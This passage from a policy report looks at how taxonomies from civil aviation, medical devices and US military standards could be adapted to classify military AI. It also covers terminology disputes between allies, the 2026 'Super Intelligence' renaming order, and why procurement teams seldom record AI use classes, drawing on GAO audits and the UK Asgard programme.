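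The scheme is not yet law. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal covering systems that assist people or work with them. EASA wrote it in response to the EU's AI Act and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

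In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of the next concept paper, which extends the guidance to level 3, including operations with no user present. Consultation on the draft ended on 12 August. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) also listed a level 0 for software that gathers or analyses information without dealing directly with a user or contributing to a decision.

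The conference paper says that putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough for human oversight. It suggests that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. This matters for defence because a target recommender would be at level 1B no matter how little time officers had to check each target.

EASA would also base the level of scrutiny for a software tool partly on whether people check its output. The tool may need no separate qualification if people fully and independently verify the output, but it does need qualification if they rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check. Armed forces could apply this rule almost unchanged to maintenance and planning software.

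### Common codes for accidents

Aviation also classifies events. In 1999, the US Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a government-industry group, and the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, set up a joint team to develop common categories and definitions for accident and incident reporting systems. Before this, organisations described similar events differently, which made it hard to pool their data. Existing schemes also often had no place for hazards from new technology, as the reference article *CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team (CICTT)* explains.

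Each category has a name, a short code, a definition and notes on how to use it. An event can have several codes, according to the introduction reproduced in IO-Aero's *Aviation Occurrence Categories*. If an engine fails and the pilot then loses control, for example, the investigator records both, and an analyst can later find the event by searching for either code. If only one code were allowed, the investigator would have to decide which problem mattered more, perhaps before anyone knew the answer.

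The usage notes settle cases that the definitions leave open. The team's revision log, which CAST/ICAO publish with the categories, includes a rule for drones that leave their intended path after losing their data link. Investigators code this as loss of control in flight, but if an equipment failure directly caused the lost link, they code only the equipment failure. Without this rule, two investigators could reasonably have coded the same event differently.

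A military scheme would also need a code for enemy action that investigators could combine with the others. If an enemy jams a drone and it flies off course without any part failing, investigators following the civil rule would record a loss of control. An analyst who later counted such events might conclude that the autopilot was poor.

Local codes are still used alongside common ones. In Asia and the Pacific, a regional group that monitors airspace safety keeps its own categories, such as large deviations from an assigned height. An ICAO working paper mapped these to the common categories so that officials could better understand the risk of mid-air collisions. Armed forces with established safety databases could do the same, which would take much less work than recoding every old report.

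The Australian Transport Safety Bureau keeps the scheme in its *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology* fairly small by including only categories that are reported often or are rare but important. The bureau says that a relatively simple coding scheme greatly improves the quality of its data. It gives this as a guiding principle, not an experimental result, but its long experience of coding reports makes the principle a useful warning to anyone designing a military form with 40 fields.

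### Whether people choose the same class

A shared list of classes is of little use if people apply it differently. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two officers agreed 90 per cent of the time but would agree 82 per cent of the time by chance, their kappa would be only (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

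The best-studied example in aviation is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for the US Navy and Marine Corps. It sorts the human causes of an accident into unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, poor supervision and organisational influences. In 2001, Wiegmann and Shappell applied it to 119 American commercial accidents and reported a kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, of 0.71, which researchers usually consider good. They had designed the scheme, though, so people with less experience of it might agree less.

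Later studies disagree about how reliable HFACS is. Ergai and colleagues (2016) asked 125 safety professionals who had just taken a two-day HFACS course to classify 95 causes of real industrial accidents, and found the scheme reliable. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) tested the Australian Defence Force's version at an air traffic control unit. In three field studies, agreement between coders was low for both the detailed descriptions and the broad categories. Coders were also inconsistent with their own earlier answers when they recoded the same reports months later.

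The difference may come partly from the task. Ergai and colleagues gave people causes already extracted from the accident reports, while an investigator in the field has to identify the causes before classifying them. The Australian result is probably the better guide for defence, since the people, reports and workplace were all military. It also suggests that a scheme with good published figures may not keep them after an armed force adapts it.

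AI incidents are harder to classify because the facts are often missing. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that opened in 2020, relies heavily on news reports, which seldom describe a system's settings or what its operator could see. Researchers have applied several taxonomies to it. CSET's taxonomy records the harm and whether a human was in the loop, on the loop or absent. Another, Goals, Methods and Failures, covers what the system was for, how it worked and what went wrong technically. It lets the person coding an incident mark an entry as "known" or "potential", which is a good way to avoid forced guesses.

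Far fewer people have tested agreement on these taxonomies than on HFACS, so an armed force shouldn't assume that a kappa of 0.71 carries over to them. If a report records only that "an officer approved the strike", coders can't tell whether the officer had any real control. Two coders may then disagree because one of them is guessing, and fixing that would take better reports rather than clearer definitions.

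A fairly high kappa can hide the disagreements that matter most. Suppose two officers classify 100 uses of a platform. The first marks 10 as targeting and 90 as office work. The second agrees about the 90 but marks only five of the 10 as targeting. They agree on 95 per cent of cases, chance agreement is 86 per cent, and kappa is about 0.64. Yet if the second officer's answers were used, half of the targeting uses would not get the review they need. A trial of a military classification should therefore report agreement separately for each class that triggers a duty.

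### Moving the schemes to defence

The medical grid transfers surprisingly well to military AI. Suppose "critical" means that an error could kill someone. A gun that fires by itself then goes in category IV, because its output leads directly to action. Software that assembles background intelligence goes in category II. A target recommender could go in category III, because it guides an officer's next step. But if officers act on its list within minutes, it meets IMDRF's description of information for immediate or near-term action and moves up to category IV. The grid therefore distinguishes between slow and fast uses of the same software, which a classification that only separates autonomous weapons from other systems doesn't do.

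The US military already has a similar classification. Its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), classifies software by the severity of a possible accident and how much control the software has. If an error could kill, software that controls dangerous equipment by itself gets index 1, the most demanding. Software that only gives an operator information for a decision gets index 3 at the same severity. At index 1, engineers have to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do thorough safety testing. At index 3, they can leave out the analysis of the design and code.

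This is strong evidence that armed forces can use a grid with real duties attached. But the grid's index for advisory software doesn't depend on how long the operator has to consider the advice, a weakness the medical grid partly avoids. Reviewers also learn little about a machine-learning system by reading its code. EASA's requirements for training data would be a useful addition, because many of the errors start in that data.

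Operating conditions are harder to define when there is an adversary. SAE's design domain works because rain and darkness don't adapt to a car's weaknesses. An enemy can study a classifier and then change camouflage, plant decoys or jam the link, so a weapon may leave the conditions its designers tested even if the weather and terrain stay the same. A military classification should still record operating conditions, including the types of deception that testers tried, but the entry would need more frequent review because it would go out of date faster than a carmaker's.

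Defence also lacks an outside regulator like EASA, which can refuse to approve a manufacturer's aircraft. Armed forces mostly approve their own equipment, but they can still separate the people who want a system from those who judge its safety. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An independent review by Charles Haddon-Cave condemned the aircraft's safety case, the document meant to show it was safe to fly, and found that officials had treated it as mere paperwork. Britain then created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying. The authority is part of the Ministry of Defence, so it isn't independent of government, but it doesn't report to the commanders who need the aircraft.

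Nimrod is a warning as well as a precedent. The aircraft's safety case put many hazards into categories, but the work was done badly and nobody with enough independence stopped it. A regulator for military AI would need to examine how systems are really used as well as the completed forms.

Secrecy does the most damage to shared learning. Civil aviation can improve its categories because investigators in many countries publish reports and code them in similar ways. Patients and doctors can complain about a medical device. People hit by an air strike may not know that software was involved, and they have few ways to report an error to the force that used it. Even if they report one, the force may reject the claim, as the US military did after the Barisha strike. If an armed force counts only the errors it accepts, its incident data will make its systems look safer than they are.

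Armed forces could still share some information within these limits. HFACS came out of military accident investigations, so they can evidently collect and classify embarrassing information about their own mistakes. They could publish the categories and the rules for using them, keep individual entries secret, and exchange coded reports with close allies. Outside groups that investigate civilian harm could then use the same codes, and an inspector with access to the secret entries could look for incidents that appear in only one set of records.

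## Whether defence needs its own vocabulary

Allies who exchange coded incident reports need the codes to mean the same thing in both countries. They could borrow terms that civilian bodies have defined, write a scheme for defence, or keep their national vocabularies and record how the terms correspond.

### Borrowing civilian terms

Borrowing civilian terms saves a lot of work. In July 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started drafting a framework for managing AI risk, with 18 months of discussion planned among companies, academics and foreign governments. A supplier that sells to both hospitals and armies would also have only one set of terms to learn.

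In 2022, CSET proposed that the Pentagon take most of its terms from NIST's draft. The Pentagon already had five principles for AI, but some of them combined several ideas. Its definition of "reliable", for example, covered safety, security and effectiveness, which engineers test in different ways. It left out whether performance holds up over time, which is what NIST means by "reliability". In CSET's example, software that recognises missile launchers starts out 99.99 per cent correct and declines to 98 per cent, so its mistakes per 10,000 launchers rise from one to 200.

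| Pentagon principle | CSET's proposal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Use "reliability", with separate terms for safety and security | Engineers have to test each property separately |
| Governable | Use "safe" and "accuracy" | NIST's idea of safety already includes shutting down a system that misbehaves |
| Equitable | Use "managing bias" | Bias can appear after a system enters service |
| Responsible | Keep | The Pentagon has authority over both developers and users |
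| Traceable | Keep | It requires staff to understand the technology, which NIST can't demand |

CSET would also have added several terms that the principles only implied or omitted, including robustness, explainability and interpretability. Explainability concerns how an algorithm works, while interpretability concerns what its output means. An operator under fire needs to know what a warning means, and a planner with more time may also want to know how the software produced it.

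Both principles that CSET would keep put duties on people. This suggests that civilian terms describe a machine's properties well but military authority less well. NIST's terms also describe qualities any system might have, so they can't be used to sort systems into kinds. For example, a target recommender and a payroll program could both be reliable, safe and interpretable.

The Pentagon seems to have kept its own vocabulary. In its 2026 review, the congressional watchdog checked projects against the department's own tenets. The think tank Brookings (2024) publishes a glossary by American security experts, last updated in January 2026, that still quotes the Pentagon's definitions of "traceable" and "reliable". But the glossary's definition of transparency matches NIST's draft almost word for word, so some experts have borrowed individual terms from NIST without adopting its whole vocabulary.

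Australian researchers borrowed a method of describing whole systems. Devitt explains how the Responsible AI in Defence (RAID) toolkit, published in 2023, reworks a classification from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The toolkit asks for eight descriptions:

- what the AI is and how it functions
- the algorithms and hardware behind it
- how operators interact with it
- the data it needs in use
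- what it produces, and how people or machines receive the output
- whom or what its actions affect
- the military setting
- how it fits into the wider system of control over operations

These descriptions come much closer than NIST's terms to the record a military buyer needs. The sixth description would have to mention the people on Lavender's list, who never use the software and might not appear in a description written around the user. The eighth could include the rules on who approves a strike.

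The weakness is that officials answer in their own words. One officer might write that a system "supports targeting" and another that it "ranks persons of interest", and neither answer would trigger a review unless somebody added classes and rules. Devitt used the toolkit to define military AI for a study of responsibility, so it is at least useful for research. It is unclear how much Australian buyers have used it.

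An armed force that borrows a vocabulary also doesn't control later versions of it. Between two drafts in 2022, NIST grouped its 12 characteristics under seven headings, several of which covered more than one idea. CSET preferred the 12 separate terms because engineers could turn them into requirements more easily. A force that dislikes such a change has to adopt it anyway or maintain the old list itself, which loses much of the benefit of borrowing.

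### A scheme written for defence

A defence scheme could start from matters that civilian terms describe poorly, such as who may approve a target and what a commander has delegated. It could also set a single meaning for words that different professions use differently.

Panellists at the UN webinar on military AI in May 2026 discussed many such words, and Richard reports that one panellist distinguished accuracy from predictability. In AI research, accuracy is the percentage of correct answers on a particular test set. Predictability, as diplomats use it for autonomous weapons, means being able to anticipate how a weapon will behave in all the circumstances where forces expect to use it. A classifier that labels 950 of 1,000 desert photographs correctly is 95 per cent accurate on that test, but the test doesn't measure how it would perform in snow. A diplomat who treats the two words as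 synonyms could mistake the test result for evidence that a weapon is predictable.

Some panellists also complained that AI developers have given new meanings to "safety" and "red teaming", which were already established terms in safety and security engineering. This is an argument against borrowing terms from the AI industry in particular, because an armed force with an existing safety standard could end up with two meanings of "safe" in one contract.

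The panellists called for an officially endorsed, technically informed taxonomy that breaks down concepts such as human oversight and human-machine teaming by function, domain and scale. Function presumably means the job the system does, domain means land, sea, air, space or cyberspace, and scale means how many systems or decisions are involved. The breakdown would help because overseeing one underwater drone looking for mines is very different from overseeing 500 drones attacking vehicles. The mine-hunting operator may be able to examine every contact, while the other operator can probably only start or stop the group.

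Scale is the most useful addition, since neither workflow role nor weapon autonomy covers it. But a defence taxonomy would also need a separate entry for delegation, which function, domain and scale don't cover. Two forces could use the same number of drones for the same job in the same place, with one requiring approval for each attack and the other approving an area for the whole night.

One panellist thought worked examples would be especially valuable to states that can't yet afford military AI but expect to buy it. Those states have little experience with it, so without examples they would depend heavily on suppliers' descriptions.

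The main difficulty is getting governments to endorse a taxonomy. Panellists, rather than governments, called for one, and diplomats in Geneva spent two years arguing about the single verb "identify". A taxonomy with 50 contested terms could take far longer. A smaller group of states could move faster, and the European Defence Agency has already proposed a starting point, but states outside the group would have less reason to accept the result.

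*The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration* (Warner and Romansky, 2026) calls for a common way to talk about military AI across services, agencies and countries. Warner and Romansky consider the lack of shared definitions and reliable data a bigger obstacle to governing military AI than advanced weapons. They connect a shared lexicon with databases such as AIMID, which gather information on military AI and could give officials better evidence for their decisions.

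It makes sense to build a lexicon and a database together, because someone entering systems in a database has to decide where each one goes. This can expose vagueness that people would otherwise miss for years in an agreed definition of "decision support". Hard cases show where the definition needs a usage note. The aviation accident categories gained their rule for drones that lose their data link in this way.

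Some fields in a public database are harder to fill than others, though, because brochures and news reports seldom cover a system's settings or its reviewers' workload. Even basic facts may be in dispute, as with the Kargu-2 drone in Libya. In such cases, the best entry would give both the analysts' account and the manufacturer's, with the evidence for each, instead of choosing a single class. Armed forces could use the same fields in their secret inventories and fill in what public sources leave out.

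### Keeping national terms and mapping between them

Mapping lets each country keep its own terms. These appear in laws, manuals and training courses, and replacing them all would be expensive. A mapping can also preserve differences that a common term would hide.

Since 2019, Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial talks on AI in national security. The American and Chinese teams decided to write parallel glossaries so that each would know what the other meant. The American team published its first version in August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. Brookings stresses that none of the definitions is official, although the team took many of them from government documents.

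Matching terms is hard even within the American glossary, before anyone compares the two versions. The entry for "chain of decision" lists six steps, ending with "task termination" and "task reset". Under it, the American team put four terms from US targeting practice, such as "target acquisition" and "positive identification". None of the four covers ending or resetting a task, although a separate entry on governability covers switching off a system. For "intelligent weapons", the team defined intelligence in unmanned systems, which isn't quite the same thing.

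A country may not have one consistent vocabulary to map. The glossary's definition of unmanned systems excludes missiles, but its definition of a guided missile begins "An unmanned vehicle". The Americans noted the conflict in a footnote. An ally that mapped only one definition could be wrong about whether an American rule on unmanned vehicles applies to missiles.

A good mapping should record where definitions of the same term differ, as they do for "autonomous weapon". The American glossary uses the Pentagon's definition, which includes weapons that an operator can override. China's government defined lethal autonomous weapons much more narrowly in a 2018 position paper for the UN weapons talks. The paper listed five basic characteristics, including the absence of human control throughout the task, no means of stopping the weapon once it has started, and an ability to learn beyond what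 people expect.

A ship's defensive gun that the crew can switch off is autonomous in the American sense but not in the Chinese one. The same is true of the Harpy, an Israeli missile that hunts for radars, because it at least lacks the ability to learn and expand its own functions. If the two governments agreed to ban "autonomous weapons" and each applied its own definition, the United States would have to give up weapons it has used for decades, while China might give up nothing. Translating one term as the other would hide this difference, so a mapping between them should state that the Chinese term is narrower and list a few weapons that only the American term covers.

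Mapping every pair of vocabularies soon becomes impractical. NATO has 32 members, so mapping each one's terms directly to every other's would take 32 × 31 ÷ 2 = 496 mappings. If one country revised a definition, officials would have to check 31 of them. If each member instead mapped its terms to a shared reference list, the alliance would need only 32 mappings, and one country's revision would affect only its own.

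Matching countries' terms through a shared reference list loses some detail. Suppose one country's term covers only weapons that attack people, and another's covers only weapons that nobody can recall. Both are narrower than "autonomous weapon" on the shared list, but the countries can't tell from this how far their terms overlap. They would still need to directly compare the terms that matter most to a joint operation.

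A reference list of this kind is a small defence-specific scheme, so armed forces don't have to choose one approach for their whole vocabulary. They could borrow civilian terms for properties such as reliability and robustness, which engineers already have tests for. They could write their own short list of terms for workflow role, delegated authority and what happens when nobody responds. National legal terms could stay as they are and be mapped to that list. Governments would then have to agree on far fewer words than a complete military taxonomy would require.

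### Agreeing on words but not on duties

Even an accurate translation can't prevent misunderstanding if the original phrase has no settled meaning. Suppose two allies both promise "appropriate human judgement" over the use of force. The first requires an officer to examine every target. The second lets a commander approve a type of target within a set area for six hours. During a joint operation, the second ally's software passes 40 targets to the first ally's aircraft. The pilots may assume that an officer has examined each target, although nobody has.

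Panellists at the UN webinar had noticed this kind of problem in multilateral texts. According to Richard, they warned that agreement on broad principles often breaks down when states put them into practice, which affects how well allies can work together and limit civilian harm.

Governments often have good reasons to accept vague wording anyway. It makes consensus easier and can keep talks going until positions change. It also lets a government avoid committing itself before it knows what the technology will do, or revealing how its weapons work. A government that already has advanced weapons may gain more from this than its neighbours do, because it can keep using them while others argue about the wording.

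Ambiguity does more harm once forces have to act on the words. Diplomats can leave "appropriate" undefined for ten years, but the pilots in the example need to know what it means before they take off. A vague phrase also makes it hard to hold another state to its promise. Even word order can leave room for argument, as with the UN group's late change to "control and human judgment", which a Korean opinion piece in OhmyNews attributes to the American delegation.

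New words can also weaken existing duties. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, gives "bias mitigation" as an example. Human rights law requires states to eliminate discrimination, but mitigating bias only means reducing it. A government that adopted the newer phrase could claim success after making a discriminatory system somewhat less discriminatory. Kgomosotho compares this with terms such as "expanded imminence", which governments introduced after the 11 September 2001 attacks as they tried to reshape the law on the use of force.

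This is a serious objection to CSET's advice that the Pentagon replace "equitable" with "managing bias", but CSET had a different problem in mind. Its example is a system trained to recognise woodland camouflage, which might need adjusting if the force moved to a region where the enemy wears a different pattern. That bias is a technical error that engineers have to keep managing, and it doesn't discriminate against anyone. If the same system were more likely to mistake members of one ethnic group for fighters, the legal duty would apply.

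Kgomosotho is right about legal texts, and CSET about engineering documents. The engineers' phrase causes problems when it appears in a policy that people read as a statement of legal duty. A glossary could use "performance difference" for the camouflage problem and keep "discrimination" for unlawful treatment of people, with a note that the first can be evidence of the second.

Kgomosotho regards the debate over "meaningful human control" as a model for dealing with new terms. Campaigners introduced the phrase, and many states and UN bodies adopted it, while other states rejected it. The debate has been slow, but governments have examined what the words would commit them to. The American glossary defines the phrase in three parts: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they know enough to ensure that the attack is lawful; and testing and training allow them to control the weapon.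 This definition is much easier to apply than the phrase alone, but it doesn't settle whether one decision can cover 40 targets.

Worked cases would show more clearly what each government means by a phrase it accepts. Each could state whether the phrase permits approving 40 targets together, or letting a weapon search for six hours after its last contact with an operator. Two allies that gave different answers might still work together, because one could then arrange its own check of the other's targets. Some governments would refuse to answer publicly, but allies could exchange answers privately before an operation.

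### Renaming artificial intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which tells US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in official correspondence, reports, websites and policy documents. The order's stated reason, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, is that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the older term came into use.

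The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already defines as "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. The new term therefore covers PANDA, the air force's maintenance forecaster, as well as the most capable language models.

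The definition could still change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new one for legislation. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that only Congress can change the statutory definition, and that broadening or narrowing it could change which products existing laws cover.

The Pentagon has adopted the name without changing the rules. On 13 November it renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, and its existing programmes continue. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* also describes a Marine Corps message of 23 October that keeps the same rules on acquisition, security and responsible use. But Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some federal agencies were still using "AI" as of early December.

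The Pentagon's new name, "Super Intelligence", is easily confused with "superintelligence", which researchers already use for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. OhmyNews compares the change to calling every wind a typhoon, which would leave no word for a real one. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Someone who read about the bill and then about the Pentagon's "Super Intelligence" for maintenance could easily think the bill would ban maintenance software.

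Different names for the same thing do less harm when everyone knows that they match. After a summit in September, American and Chinese officials set up a channel that the summit document called the "US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American term but continued to use "artificial intelligence". Officials on both sides can easily translate between the two terms. They are more likely to misunderstand each other over "autonomous weapon", because both sides use the phrase and may not notice that they mean different weapons by it.

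The change also complicates inventories. Agencies don't have to rewrite old contracts, so federal records will contain both names for years, and a search for "artificial intelligence" will miss many newer records. NIST has started changing its wording too, so any armed force that borrowed its terms by name would have to update its forms or explain the difference. A permanent code for each class would avoid most of this work. Officials could change the name without changing the code, and a search for the code would find maintenance forecasters bought in both 2024 and 2027.

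## Why procurement teams often do not use the classifications

A permanent code for each class is useful only if somebody enters it when the force buys a system. Nobody seems to have counted how many military AI purchases were recorded with a class for workflow role, weapon autonomy or delegated authority.

### What the audits show

The closest evidence comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) made seven recommendations to the Pentagon, including that it establish common AI terminology and make a proper plan for its AI inventory, which left out classified activities at the time. GAO has since closed six of the seven as implemented. It closed the terminology recommendation because the Pentagon's AI office issued a lexicon memo in September 2023. Officials also said they would base their AI terms on a NIST glossary.

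The Pentagon has officially had a common vocabulary for three years, and it draws more on NIST than the department's own tenets suggest. GAO said it closed the recommendation because the Pentagon had issued the memo, but that does not show whether contracts use the terms. In the recommendation that remains open, GAO asked for guidance on who is responsible for what in AI work. In August 2026, officials expected to finish that guidance by April 2027, five years after GAO asked for it.

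GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI and that the military services had none of their own. In April 2026, GAO still listed all four of its recommendations on this as open. But the notes beneath them seem to date from 2023 and early 2024, when the Pentagon planned to publish an instruction by September 2024, so they may not reflect later work.

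GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases, four of them by the Pentagon, and 44 related contracts and agreements. None of the four purchasing agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases. The Pentagon agreed to GAO's recommendation that it start, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in July.

These reviews found that guidance was missing and records were incomplete, so few buyers probably classified systems consistently, though the reviews don't show how many failed to. GAO studied how agencies buy AI, what gets in their way and whether they share what they learn, and its 13 cases aren't a representative sample. Most claims that buyers ignore taxonomies are therefore expert opinion.

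Buyers do use some classifications, including for AI. Before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon and the government's central buying agency had authorised Claude for "Impact Level 4 and 5" workloads, a security grading for unclassified data, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic also obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The grading and the clearance determine what data a product may handle and where a company may work, so a buyer can't ignore them. Procurement teams use the codes that control money, contracts and access to data, but they have little reason to record what an output is for or who may act on it.

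### From a stated need to a system in use

The table shows a purchase in six steps. The middle column lists the kinds of codes or labels that American buyers already use, and the last column the requirements that could change depending on the system's class.

| Step | Existing code or label | What a class of use could change |
|---|---|---|
| Stated need | Budget programme | Whether the force needs AI for this job, and how much human review to plan for |
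| Tender | Catalogue entry; commercial or custom product | Which contract routes are open, and what documents bidders must supply |
| Evaluation | Price and technical merit | Which errors count most against a bid |
| Contract | Product or service; data rights | Logging, notice of new models and the right to test |
| Testing | Security level | Test cases and pass marks |
| Fielding | Authorisation to operate | Who may approve a new use |

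Budgets are organised by programme. The administration's request for 2027, for example, includes $53.6 billion for an initiative called Drone Dominance and $6.7 billion for F-35 aircraft, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). An official could use the Drone Dominance figure to trace spending on drones, but couldn't tell how much of it will go on drones that select their own targets.

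Some purchases include AI for which the buyer stated no need. The General Services Administration (GSA), the central buying agency, bought software to track building maintenance and received a chatbot with it. Officials told GAO that the vendor had offered the chatbot as an extra, not to meet a requirement. A classification that starts from the buyer's requirement would not have covered the chatbot.

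The contract chosen at the tender stage can limit what a buyer can require later. The Federal Emergency Management Agency wanted AI to help communities plan for natural disasters. Its officials couldn't meet their deadlines with a new contract, so they used an existing one, whose terms didn't let them require the vendor to test the planning features after the award. If a military buyer did this with a target recommender, the force might have no contractual way to make the supplier investigate a rising error rate. A rule for that class of system could prevent this by requiring testing terms in any contract used to buy targeting software.

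Evaluating bids requires people who know what to ask. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that they struggled to write good criteria for choosing a benefits software supplier because they lacked technical experts. A system's class could give such a team a starting list of questions. These would cover faults that the software misses in maintenance forecasting, and civilian objects that it mistakes for military ones in target nomination.

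The contract then determines who may use the output. Another FEMA team bought AI to assess disaster damage, but couldn't share its outputs with state and federal partners because it hadn't obtained the data rights to do so when it awarded the contract. Filling in the "next user" field from the sample record for Maven would have led the team to consider this before signing. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Maven programme held a two-day meeting on data rights for lawyers, contracting staff and programme staff, and officials still wanted more training.

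Testing and fielding already have formal checkpoints. Under guidance from the White House budget office, an appropriate official should authorise an AI system before an agency deploys it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each new Claude model with prompts that imitated real work, and compared its answers with those of earlier models and people. These testers could use a system's class to decide which work to imitate.

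### Seven explanations

Seven explanations for buyers' neglect of the classifications seem plausible, but the evidence for them varies a great deal.

Procurement teams often do not use the classifications, probably mainly because putting a system in a class creates no duties. Buyers have to deal with security levels, and with Directive 3000.09 if a weapon needs senior review. The Pentagon's AI tenets are only guidance, and several projects had not aligned their requirements with them. This pattern is consistent with duties driving use but does not prove it, because security levels also have specialist staff to apply them.

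Recent policy has given buyers even less reason to distinguish between uses. In a January 2026 AI strategy, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services. The clause is the same for a payroll assistant and a target recommender, although Directive 3000.09 still applies to weapons.

Pressure for speed is another well-supported explanation. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed said traditional purchasing was a poor match for the pace of AI development, and leaders at Veterans Affairs said awarding a contract under the standard rules could take two years. FEMA's planning tool shows how haste can leave a buyer without useful terms. But a buyer who already knows the use might need only a few minutes to enter a class, so speed explains missing tests better than it explains a missing label. Richard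 reports that some panellists at the UN webinar in May blamed a "fabricated urgency" for cutting tests short. They wanted governments to slow purchasing down, though officials who have waited two years for a contract may consider the urgency real.

All five agencies also reported too few technical experts. In a separate review, GAO recommended that the Pentagon assign responsibility and set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce, and the department only partly agreed. The shortage's effect on classification depends on the scheme. A form with 40 technical fields would require experts the team doesn't have, but a short list of classes with tests attached could save a generalist from designing an evaluation from scratch.

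The evidence that vendors' labels are to blame is weaker. GAO found that vendors sometimes introduce AI that nobody specified, and Anduril's varying descriptions of its Altius drone show how loosely a seller can use a term. Richard also reports experts' concern that nobody independently verifies some vendors' performance figures. A hurried buyer may well copy a vendor's label, but GAO's cases don't include one in which such a label replaced an official class.

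Secrecy makes the records hard to share. GAO chose its civilian cases partly from public inventories, but for the Pentagon it worked from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities. Most buyers and suppliers can't consult that list, and outsiders can't check whether two offices would put the same system in the same category.

Buying software as a service explains why classes go out of date better than it explains why nobody enters them, though it is often blamed because the product keeps changing. Most of the contracts and agreements that GAO reviewed in depth were for services. The label "service" stays correct when the model changes, which is convenient for whoever pays the bills but doesn't help a tester. A class based on use can go out of date within weeks, but each renewal is a natural time for the buyer to update the record. GAO also found that a service is often the better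 way to buy AI, because a model needs continual assessment.

There is very little evidence on whether buyers ignore schemes because they had no part in writing them. The webinar panel that called for an official taxonomy consisted of researchers from two universities and an institute. Grand-Clément wrote the UNIDIR list of tasks for a survey of military uses, not as a purchasing form. Such schemes may well not suit contracting officers, but to test this, somebody would have to give officers two versions of a form and see which one they complete correctly.

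### Asgard and the "Decide" step

For the British army's Asgard programme, the Ministry of Defence did use workflow role, but only at the top of the contract. Asgard is meant to help British forces find and strike targets faster and at greater distances. In January 2026, the ministry named 26 companies that can supply it over four years, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026). They include the military AI firms Anduril and Helsing, but also BT and Deloitte.

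The companies are part of a framework called Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence, which sets the suppliers and general terms before the buyer places particular orders. It covers the decide step of a sense-decide-effect sequence, in which forces detect a target, decide what to do and then act. Its five lots are data integration, accelerators, applications, edge storage and compute (hardware near the fighting), and services.

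The lots make commercial sense because a company that makes rugged computers can bid for hardware without knowing about targeting, and the ministry can compare similar offers. But the lots are a poor guide to risk. A program that ranks targets and one that chooses a supply route could both be "applications" for the Decide step. The framework also covers "operational decision-support and decision-making software", which puts software that advises an officer under the same heading as software that makes the decision itself.

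Computer Weekly describes the purchases as autonomous targeting systems, while the ministry calls them "decision-supporting capabilities". Neither label fits all five lots. The ministry also says there must be "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This requirement is for weapons, so it may not apply to software that only produces a list of targets.

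Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, calls the ministry's policy "vague to the point of meaninglessness". Its director, Chris Cole, says faster targeting will inevitably mean more civilian casualties. The first criticism is fair, judging by the published wording. The second is a prediction, and whether it comes true would depend on how the army uses the time it saves. If software finds a vehicle ten minutes sooner, an officer could spend those minutes checking the vehicle or attacking something else.

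The ministry could fix this without redesigning the framework. It could keep the five lots for choosing suppliers and require each order to state who receives the output, what they may do with it and what happens if they don't respond. No one is likely to know these details before the order stage.

### The Anthropic contract

In their dispute, Anthropic and the Pentagon grouped uses differently. The Pentagon had used special versions of Claude through other companies' platforms since March 2025. Anthropic's policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". That autumn, they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions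 but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

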